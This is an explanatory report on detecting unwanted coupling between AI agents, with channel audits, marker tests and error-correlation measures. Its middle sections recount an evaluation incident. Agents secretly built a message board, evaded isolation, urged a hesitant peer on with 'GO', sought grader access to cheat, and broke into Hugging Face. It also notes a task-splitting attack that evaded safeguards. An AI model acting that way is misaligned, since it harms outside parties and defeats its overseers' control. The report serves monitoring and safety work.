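# Monitoring multi-agent AI systems for unwanted coupling and synchronisation between agents

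## What coupling between AI agents means

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It runs in a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (edits a file, runs a command, sends a message), and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. A multi-agent system is a set of agents working in one setting, where each can affect what the others do or know. The agents may be different products or many copies of the same one.

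In an ordinary example from software development, a coding agent writes a change to a program, and three reviewing agents check it for faults before a person accepts or rejects it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a product much like this. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel and then verify their findings to weed out false alarms, while a human still decides whether to approve the change. Anthropic runs the product on nearly all its own code changes, and the share that get substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

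Coupling is any statistical dependence between agents' behaviour. For example, people add more reviewers because they expect one to catch a fault that another misses, but whether this happens depends on how the reviewers' mistakes are related. Two reviewers, A and B, are uncoupled if knowing that one missed a fault doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. The probability that both miss it then equals the probability that A misses it times the probability that B misses it. If the probability that both miss it is higher or lower than that product, the reviewers are coupled.

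### Common causes, influence and timing

Agents that have never been in contact can still show coupling through a common cause, which is something they share that makes them behave alike, such as a model, a prompt or an input. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two cases. When copies of one model all came online at the same time to build a game, 18 of 30 created a branch (a named line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in the same run could have copied each other, but a title that recurs across separate runs almost certainly comes from the model or the prompt.

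Agents can also be coupled through influence, when one agent's output changes what another agent does. Influence needs a channel, meaning any route by which one agent's output can reach another, whether or not anyone intended it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a route a link, and includes messages, structured calls between programs and shared files. It uses "coupling" for dependence that runs over links. This report also counts dependence from common causes, because three identical approvals look the same to an observer whichever process produced them. Reid and colleagues also found in conversations with industry that few organisations yet connect agents on purpose, but that assistants working for different employees already come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

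The most obvious way agents become coupled is through the messages they send each other. An earlier report from the same group at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, gives an invented example of a manufacturer's supply chain. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and the logistics agent books the trucks, each doing its job competently on the input it received.

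Agents can also influence each other through a shared environment or resource, without exchanging messages. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system of limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with small programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs. In a pricing game, agents that could not communicate directly still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board.

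A shared environment can also act as a common cause, which can be hard to tell apart from influence between agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes between behaviour that spreads from agent to agent and behaviour that a feature of the environment sets off in every agent that meets it. For example, a misleading comment in a codebase is a common cause for all the agents that read it if a person wrote it, but if an agent wrote it, that agent is influencing the others. The readers' behaviour may look identical in both cases, but correcting the comment only deals with the first, because an agent that wrote one misleading comment can write another.

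Synchronisation is dependence in timing, where agents act at the same time or in the same rhythm. Synchronisation and agreement about content can occur separately. Three reviewers can make the same mistake hours apart, and three agents can send unrelated requests to a server in the same second. Like other coupling, synchronisation can come from a shared cause, such as a scheduler that starts every agent at midnight, or from influence, such as one agent acting on another's signal. Anthropic saw a version of synchronisation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting (betraying the other) but both lose if both defect. The agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

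### Three reviewers who each miss one fault in ten

Suppose each of the three reviewing agents misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of faults. If the agents are identical and miss the same faults, all three miss 10%, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

Real systems fall somewhere between fully independent and fully coupled. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which the agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.1ρ + 0.001(1 − ρ). Even at ρ = 0.01, roughly twice as many faults get through as when the reviewers err independently.

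Shared input alone can make agents fail together much more often. Suppose three agents review the same work, and a fifth of all faults are hard. Each reviewer misses half of the hard faults and none of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. Even if the three err independently on any given hard fault, 2.5% of all faults get past all three, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent across all faults. Using agents from three vendors would not help if the same faults are hard for all of them.

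| How the misses line up | Faults missed by each reviewer, per 1,000 | Faults missed by all three, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spots never overlap | 100 | 0 |
| Independent | 100 | 1 |
| Shared outcome 1% of the time | 100 | about 2 |
| Independent, but a fifth of faults are hard | 100 | 25 |
| Shared outcome half the time | 100 | about 50 |
| Identical | 100 | 100 |

The middle column is the same in every row, so an auditor who tested one reviewer on a million faults and read every line it wrote would learn its error rate very precisely but not which row of the table the system is in. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a general formula for two agents. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between their failures, which is a property of the pair. If the covariance is unknown, the Fréchet–Hoeffding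 bounds give only a range for the chance of joint failure, which for the three reviewers is 0 to 10%. The upper end is a real concern because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, a reviewing agent is very often the same model as the writer with a different prompt. In their own test, two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed.

A record of how all three reviewers did on the same known faults shows whether they are independent or identical. Independent reviewers would split on 27% of the faults, with at least one catching the fault and at least one missing it, while identical reviewers would never split. Agreement is therefore an unreliable sign of quality. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that correlated failure (agents failing on the same cases more often than independent agents would) can look exactly like successful corroboration.

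Whether coupling helps or hurts reliability depends on how the agents are arranged. If three agents that each fail 10% of the time form a chain in which every stage must succeed, the chain succeeds 72.9% of the time when their failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always fail together. Dependence that makes a set of checks less reliable can therefore make a pipeline more reliable than multiplying the stages' success rates would suggest.

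### From hiring algorithms to safe agents in unsafe groups

People worried about this kind of sameness before language-model agents existed. Writers on computer security borrowed the term monoculture from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a whole crop of one variety. They usually worried about a rare shock that no copy would survive. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sameness can do harm even without such a shock.

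In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, each taking the best remaining candidate on its list. Under two fairly mild conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better using it whatever its rival does, but both firms would be better off if they both used human evaluators.

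At a certain level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between using it too and keeping its own human evaluator. If the firm hires first, it gains from the algorithm's greater accuracy. If it hires second, it does worse with the shared list than with a private one, and this loss exactly offsets the gain. But a firm that keeps its own evaluator would do better still if its rival had kept one too, because a less accurate rival that hires first tends to leave better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if they both used human evaluators than if they both used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms strictly prefer to use it, even though they would still be better off with human evaluators.

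*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the 2021 author is Jon Kleinberg) proves for a more general version of the model that firms choosing selfishly get at least half the best achievable total. The proof assumes that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This is reassuring about hiring, but the bound doesn't apply to redundant checks. Two copies of a reviewer that misses 5% of faults let 5% through, while two independent reviewers that each miss 10% let 1% through. Using the more accurate model for both reviews would therefore let through five times as many faults.

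Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss both sources of coupling in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a broad survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder. They sort failures by the agents' incentives: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion where agents ought to compete. They also list seven risk factors, one of which, network effects, covers both the spread of errors between agents and the correlated failures of agents built on a few similar models. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The model is long out of date, so the rate of decay is weak evidence about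 current agents, but a loss that looks tolerable in one step can still accumulate over several.

Later that year, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the supply-chain example, narrowed the question to agents under one organisation's control and still identified six ways for the group to fail. One, "monoculture collapse", corresponds closely to common cause, since agents on similar models share a blind spot. In the paper's example, five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, confidently miss the same new scheme. Another, "conformity bias", corresponds closely to influence, since agents come to agree by deferring to one another. The other four are cascading errors, failed communication, poor modelling of what other agents know, and conflicting goals.

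Reid and colleagues also state the underlying principle that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. The table above gives one example, since each reviewer in it passes the same individual test. Anderson describes a more malicious case from 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and handed them to separate sub-agents. Safeguards that judged each task on its own therefore had little to flag.

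The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems as limited. Incidents since then have added to that evidence, including an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that coordinated in a setting meant to keep them independent, but there are too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

### Coupling worth having

Coupling can be useful. A review would be pointless if the reviewing agent's comments never changed what the coding agent wrote. Division of labour also involves coupling, as when an agent sees another working on one file and moves to a different one. In the best row of the table, the reviewers' blind spots never overlap. This is a form of dependence, and no set of independent reviewers could match it.

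Anthropic's search for security flaws gives some idea of the benefit of coupling. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while separate agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because it used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods found about as many vulnerabilities for the same effort. The small overlap is better evidence of a benefit, since only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods. The connected agents specialised and built their own tools, which led them to vulnerabilities the separate agents missed.

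The same connections also cause problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists stale reads (where an agent works from an out-of-date copy), conflicting writes and unclear ownership. Coupling is unwanted when it defeats redundancy that someone relies on or spreads an error further than it would otherwise have gone. It is also unwanted when it connects agents that their operators meant to keep separate, even if the agents perform well.

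A monitor (a person, program or model that watches agents and raises alarms) therefore has to compare the coupling it observes with the coupling the design calls for, because dependence alone isn't a fault. In the review example, the reviewers' comments should change the coder's next draft. The reviewers should see the coder's work, but the coder's confidence in it should not sway them. No information should pass between the reviewers before they give their verdicts, and the problems they miss should overlap as little as possible.

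## Finding the channels through which agents can affect one another

Designers usually write down the links they want between agents, but the links that exist are harder to list, because any place where one agent can write and another can read is a possible channel, whatever its purpose. An audit therefore starts with an inventory of channels. Without one, auditors can't tell whether two agents that behaved alike could have influenced each other.

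### Drawing up the inventory

The first step is to list every agent, its owner, and the model and prompt it uses. Running copies of the same program should be counted separately, since each works from its own context (the text the model takes as input). The list should also include sub-agents started by other agents, and agents from earlier runs if anything they wrote can still be read.

The next step is to draw the intended links and give each one a direction. In the code-review example, links run from the coder to the reviewers and back, with none between the reviewers.

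The list should also cover everything that two or more agents share, including memory, tools, the environments where agents run their commands, caches (stores of recently fetched files), code repositories and public websites. Every link runs over some shared medium, such as a network or a file system, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. They argue that an organisation has to govern the substrate as well as the links.

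Public websites are easy to leave out of a search for channels because nobody in the organisation runs them. Anderson reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, agents in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a reconstruction of one public wiki's edit history that found about 18,000 posts from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems.

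For each shared place, the monitoring team should record which agents can write to it and which can read it. They should go by what the permissions allow rather than by how people use the place, and include file names and labels, which can carry messages just as documents can. Four agents that can all write to and read a cache have 4 × 3 = 12 one-way channels through it. With 1,200 agents there are about 1.4 million, so checking each place is much easier than checking each pair of agents.

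In a large system, a program can work out which agents can reach which others. It builds a table W with a row for each agent and a column for each place, entering 1 where the agent can write and 0 where it can't, and a second table R of the same shape for reading. Multiplying W by the transpose of R gives, for each ordered pair of agents, the number of places through which the first can reach the second directly. If the program then sets the diagonal to zero (an agent reading its own notes doesn't count) and squares the result, any positive entry off the diagonal marks a route through one intermediary.

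People often overlook indirect routes between agents. Suppose the reviewers can't see each other's comments, but the coder revises the draft after reading reviewer A's comments and sends the new version to reviewer B. Reviewer A can then influence reviewer B through the coder. Even when the system works as designed, only the first round of reviews is free of influence between reviewers.

Permission lists can be wrong, so the last step is to test them. The tester uses one agent's tools and permissions to leave a harmless marker, such as a fresh random string, and then looks for it using another agent's tools and permissions. Looking directly is better than waiting for the second agent to mention the marker, because an agent can read something and never refer to it.

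Two checks make the result easier to trust. Before the sender writes the marker, the receiver should look for it and find nothing, which rules out an existing copy. The sender should also be able to read its own marker back, since otherwise a failed transfer might only mean that the system never stored it. Looking again after a restart is also worthwhile, because some storage locations keep what agents write between runs.

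The table below gives the result for an invented system. It has the coder and three reviewers from the earlier example, plus a contractor-run triage agent that turns customers' bug reports into tasks for the coder.

| Shared place | Who can write | Who can read | Intended link | Marker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task list | Triage | Coder | Triage to coder | Arrived |
| Code branch | Coder | Reviewers A, B, C | Coder to reviewers | Arrived |
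| Review comments | Reviewers A, B, C | Coder; reviewers A, B, C | Reviewers to coder | Reached the coder and the other reviewers |
| Package cache | Coder; reviewers A, B, C | Coder; reviewers A, B, C | None | Arrived |
| Each agent's scratch folder | That agent | That agent | None | Did not arrive |
| Public bug tracker | Triage; anyone outside | All five agents | Customers to triage | Not tested |

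The review comments open six one-way channels between reviewers, so their verdicts may not be independent. The package cache opens twelve channels, although the design calls for none. Whether the bug tracker opens any is still unknown, because another company hosts it and would have to agree to a test. All five agents can read the tracker, so one misleading post there could also influence them all at once.

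### Paths between supposedly separate runs

Wu and colleagues at Tencent did this kind of audit on public software for evaluating agents. Such software often runs many agents in parallel on separate tasks, and people reading the scores assume that the runs don't affect each other. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments across 15 public code repositories. They read the default settings, published configurations and launch instructions, and ran five tests.

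The researchers' clearest result concerns mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that runs each task in its own container (a walled-off set of software and files). By default, the containers joined the same internal network. The researchers made a marker available from one container and read it from another. They tried this with three fresh markers, and all three arrived intact. The receiving container had no copy beforehand, and it could not read the marker before it was sent. When the researchers switched off the receiving container's network, the marker no longer arrived, although the container could still run programs.

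Another system, Harbor, also uses containers but gives each project its own network. There, the sender could read its own marker, but the receiver's request timed out. So an auditor who is told that agents run "in separate containers" still has to ask how the containers are connected.

Some of the other paths did not involve networks. In one set of browser tasks, agents use separate browsers but may share accounts on the test websites. Scheduling rules keep many conflicting tasks apart, but something one agent saves could still be there when the next one logs in. Wu and colleagues inferred this path from the source code and did not test it. They did confirm that in the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, one attempt at a task could overwrite files from another because both used the same workspace. This could corrupt the scores even if no agent read another's work.

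These tests show that information can cross a boundary, but not that an agent would find the path or act on what it read. The researchers supplied the sender's address, and no language model took part. Wu and colleagues, who model the spread of unsafe behaviour as an epidemic, treat exposure and adoption separately because an agent can read something without acting on it. The tests also don't measure how often agents use such paths. The best evidence that agents do find and use them comes from an incident at OpenAI.

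### The package service that became a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well its models can exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without access to the internet. But the agents shared an internal service, Artifactory, from which they could install software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned this service into a message board, got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

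OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that when the board first formed in May, the agents built it with a shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages. They didn't need to exploit any vulnerability. A channel inventory would have shown the package service in one row, with every agent listed under both "can write" and "can read". A marker test would very probably have found the channel before the agents did.

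OpenAI's two accounts give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and start leaving their own. |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an evaluation that is using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
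| Early July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the service down. Staff rebuild it, which clears the board, but the leaders of the response are unaware of the board and its significance. |
| By 8 July | Evaluations have resumed, and agents have set up a new board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connects its own agents to the intrusion. |

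People at OpenAI therefore saw the message board at least twice before the break-in. But they had no shared understanding that agents in this evaluation should have had no contact, and that any message between them meant the isolation had failed. An inventory that listed no intended links would have given the responders on 27 June a simple rule to check their finding against.

The rebuild in early July also shows that clearing a channel doesn't close it. The agents that set up the second board ran on a model that was being trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI believes that training had reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate. When staff shut the board down on 20 July, they had to disable 311 repositories within the package service that agents had used for messages.

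OpenAI has monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it afterwards and had used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. People had also received the June alert and then let the run continue. OpenAI has since written rules on when an alert must stop a run, and is building more isolated sandboxes.

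Two outside organisations investigated what the agents had done: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

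The raw message record held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board, so counting entries would have overstated the number of messages about seventeenfold. To find out how much of the activity they could see, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they held were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A smaller amount of communication went through other parts of the package service and through outside websites.

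Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They caught the model making errors and expect that they missed others. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack. The main counts are probably about right, but claims about why particular agents acted the way they did are less certain.

One small episode shows why an inventory should lead to records of what agents read as well as what they write. On 9 July, an agent created a "mailbox", a folder where others could leave messages for it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a different agent created one too, and the investigators think it came up with the idea independently. Later still, another agent looked at an existing mailbox, noted the convention in its reasoning and made its own. A log of writes alone would show only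 a series of new mailboxes, which would suggest that the idea had been spreading from the start. The evidence that the last agent copied the idea comes from the record of what it had read.

### How far the agents changed one another

OpenAI says that messages from other agents began to influence how the agents behaved and reasoned. In one case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would go beyond its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Wijk and colleagues also found that 533 agents were active on the board when the attack took off, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it.

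The agents on the board were not a random sample, so that percentage does not show that almost any agent would have gone along with the group. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and that the messages may mainly have helped it justify what it was doing anyway. OpenAI's data support this. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, because agents with impossible tasks came across each other while looking for a way around them.

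The agents' stated motives suggest something similar. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labelled 97 as wanting access to the program that would score their work, or information about it. It labelled 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

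Much of the disagreement is about what kind of influence occurred. Agents learned from the board that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and they also learned how to get in. Hundreds of them changed what they were working on as a result. That is influence, even if they had all wanted to cheat from the beginning. It is less clear whether the messages made agents willing to do things they would otherwise have refused.

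The best evidence that they did comes from agents that put their own tasks at risk. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its task but would give the rest useful information. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to go ahead. A wish to cheat on its own task can't explain that choice. But this agent believed it had already spoiled its chance of a valid score, so it may not have thought it was giving up much.

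*The Hugging Face cascade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each agent joined once it saw enough others taking part. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% in ten hours. In the post's simulation, the same rise took about 20 minutes when all agents had the same threshold for joining, so the author concludes that the real agents differed in how readily they joined.

This is weak evidence about the cause. The curve is based on two published points, and the author's conversion from simulated rounds to minutes depends on how quickly one agent copied another's mailbox. The author also acknowledges having no evidence that the agents could see how many others had joined. Participation would have risen in much the same way if agents had responded just to news of a working method, regardless of what their peers were doing.

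The agents' behaviour also had a common cause, since about 95% of those involved ran on a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Separating the model's effect from that of the messages would require comparing similar agents with and without access to the board. The incident doesn't allow a clean comparison, because agents that never found the board had probably not gone looking for a way to cheat.

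### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board and declined to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not join. Wijk and colleagues describe another that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. For ethical reasons, a third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but it continued with other parts of the attack. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

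Agents also occasionally used the board to restrain one another. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. A filter that blocked every message on the board would have blocked this objection too.

Around 500 agents used the board without joining the attack. They can't all be counted as refusals because, according to the LessWrong post, some may not have known about the attack or may have run out of budget. Ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. An inventory should therefore include the channels from agents to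 people, which an auditor can test with a marker, as with the other channels.

### When no one can see every link

An inventory is most complete when one organisation controls every agent and everything they share. Even then, the record of the agents' activity may be scattered. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents work on a task, the information needed to reconstruct what happened is often split between their contexts, and no single log holds all of it.

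Their report for the Australian government groups deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect or change any link. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, as in a marketplace, but each governs only its own agents. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and an organisation may know nothing about who runs the other agent. For each row of the inventory, the organisation therefore needs to know whether it can inspect the link itself, has a contract that lets it ask someone else, or can do neither.

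Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with people, such as customers or suppliers, can gain an agent that its operator doesn't control and may not know about. This happens when one of those people starts using an AI browser or a personal agent. An auditor should therefore list customer and supplier accounts as possible agents, even if the software treats them as people.

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to trace a link that crosses organisations. Hugging Face could see an intruder but not the evaluation it came from, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the intrusion. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked it, as an ordinary customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had gathered, and Hugging Face confirmed that some matched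 credentials it had replaced after the attack. The agents had been keeping those files in an account at a third company, outside the systems of both.

For links like these, an organisation can log what its own agents send and receive, and ask its partners for their logs and for permission to run marker tests. If a partner refuses, the organisation should enter "unknown" rather than "none" in its inventory. In the five-agent example, the contractor may run the same triage agent for other clients, with one memory shared across all of them. The company's coder would then be linked to agents at firms the company has never dealt with, and no test of the company's own systems would reveal the link.

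## Measuring how often agents fail together without contact

An inventory of channels shows which agents could influence each other, but it can't show whether a shared mistake came from influence or from a common cause, such as a shared model. Auditors therefore need a baseline for how often the same agents fail together when they have no contact. Suppose 6% of faults get past both reviewers in a live system. If the rate is also 6% when the reviewers run apart, their shared misses are no evidence of influence. If it is only 2%, something about running together probably causes the extra shared misses.

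The baseline is useful even if nobody suspects that the agents influence each other, because it shows how much protection the extra agents would give if they were perfectly isolated.

### Running the test

The test needs a set of cases with known answers, as close as possible to the agents' real work. For the code reviewers, the set could be 200 past code changes that each contain one known fault. Each agent works through the set alone in a fresh context, and a marker test can confirm that no channel connects it to the others. The auditor records which cases each agent fails and what wrong answer it gives, then repeats the set a few times to separate chance failures from consistent ones.

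Careless test design can make errors occur together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Independently drawn answers from one model showed no such groups. Groups appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Using a fresh seed for each case avoids the first problem. If the live agents share a prompt, though, the test should keep it, because it is a shared cause of their errors.

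The next step is to compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if the agents failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) do this for each pair in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. If agent A fails on F_A of T cases and agent B fails on F_B, independent agents would share F_A × F_B / T failures on average. For example, if A misses 20 of the 200 faults and B misses 30, independent agents would have about 3 misses in common.

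Suppose they both miss 12. The variance of the number of shared failures under independence is

F_A × F_B × (T − F_A) × (T − F_B) / (T² × (T − 1)),

which comes to 2.3 here, so the standard deviation is about 1.5. The observed overlap is 5.9 standard deviations above the expected one, far too many for chance. This score grows with the number of cases, so it shows that a dependence exists but not how strong it is. Dividing it by √(T − 1) turns it into an ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones. For these two reviewers it is 0.42.

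A writer and a checker do different jobs, so they need a slightly different test. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's faults by its miss rate on faults from elsewhere. If a reviewer misses 30% of the coding agent's faults but only 10% of faults that people planted, the ratio is 3. The comparison is only fair if the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the coding agent's. Ghanem reports no experiment, but recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of fault and again whenever either agent's model changes.

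A high correlation doesn't by itself mean that the agents are built alike, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two answers to the same question correlated at 0.91 when they came from one model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. When the researchers subtracted each model's average error on each question, the correlation between answers from the same model fell to roughly zero. Copies of a model shared only the model and the question, which is what an auditor should expect from agents with no contact.

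### How many independent agents a group is worth

A correlation of 0.68 is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to convert it into a number of agents. Suppose N agents each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

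The average of M independent agents would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The effective number of independent agents equals N when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. Ten agents at r = 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more barely helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand agents at the same correlation are equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

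In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models separately on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer. Copies of the same model had a mean error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The correlation between different models was 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

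Begin and colleagues also put between 5 and 40 copies of Llama in a simulated prediction market, where agents bet on the answers. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% at every market size, while an agent working alone got 70.2%. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

These traders weren't fully separate, because each could see the current price, which earlier bets had moved. In one set of markets their errors correlated at 0.70, compared with 0.59 for Llama agents that ran separately. The visible price could explain this gap, but most of it could also be noise, because the correlation went as low as 0.60 in the paper's other markets of honest Llama agents. An auditor who wants to detect influence of this size needs to repeat the baseline enough times to know how much it varies.

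Part of the correlation comes from preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Tulu 3 model from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so the same training can make an agent more accurate while making its copies less useful for checking each other's answers.

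The exact numbers may not carry over to other systems, because the models were small and questions about popular misconceptions may be especially likely to produce shared errors. Other measurements give similar results, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine AI judges, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events with known outcomes and found a mean correlation of 0.77.

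Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had different reasons for their answers.

| Source | Whose errors | Mean correlation | What ten such agents would be worth |
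|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | One small model, estimating quantities | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Spiro | Three companies' models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Begin and colleagues | Copies of one model, two-choice questions | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Different small models, estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Begin and colleagues | Different models, two-choice questions | 0.40 | 2.2 |
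| *Nine Judges* | A panel of AI judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because some studies correlate the size of errors and others correlate only whether an answer was wrong. Nearly all this evidence comes from models answering single questions, and the errors of agents that act over many steps may be more strongly correlated or less so.

### When every agent is wrong at once

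The effective number describes an average, so it is less informative about how often all the checks fail on the same case, which matters most. Suppose the three reviewers each miss 100 faults in 1,000, and every pair shares exactly 10 misses, as independence predicts. Every pairwise correlation is then zero and the effective number is 3, but the number of faults that all three miss could be anything from 0 to 10. Independence predicts 1, so if every pair misses the same 10 faults, ten times as many get past all three as independence predicts.

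Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.1%. Similarly, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

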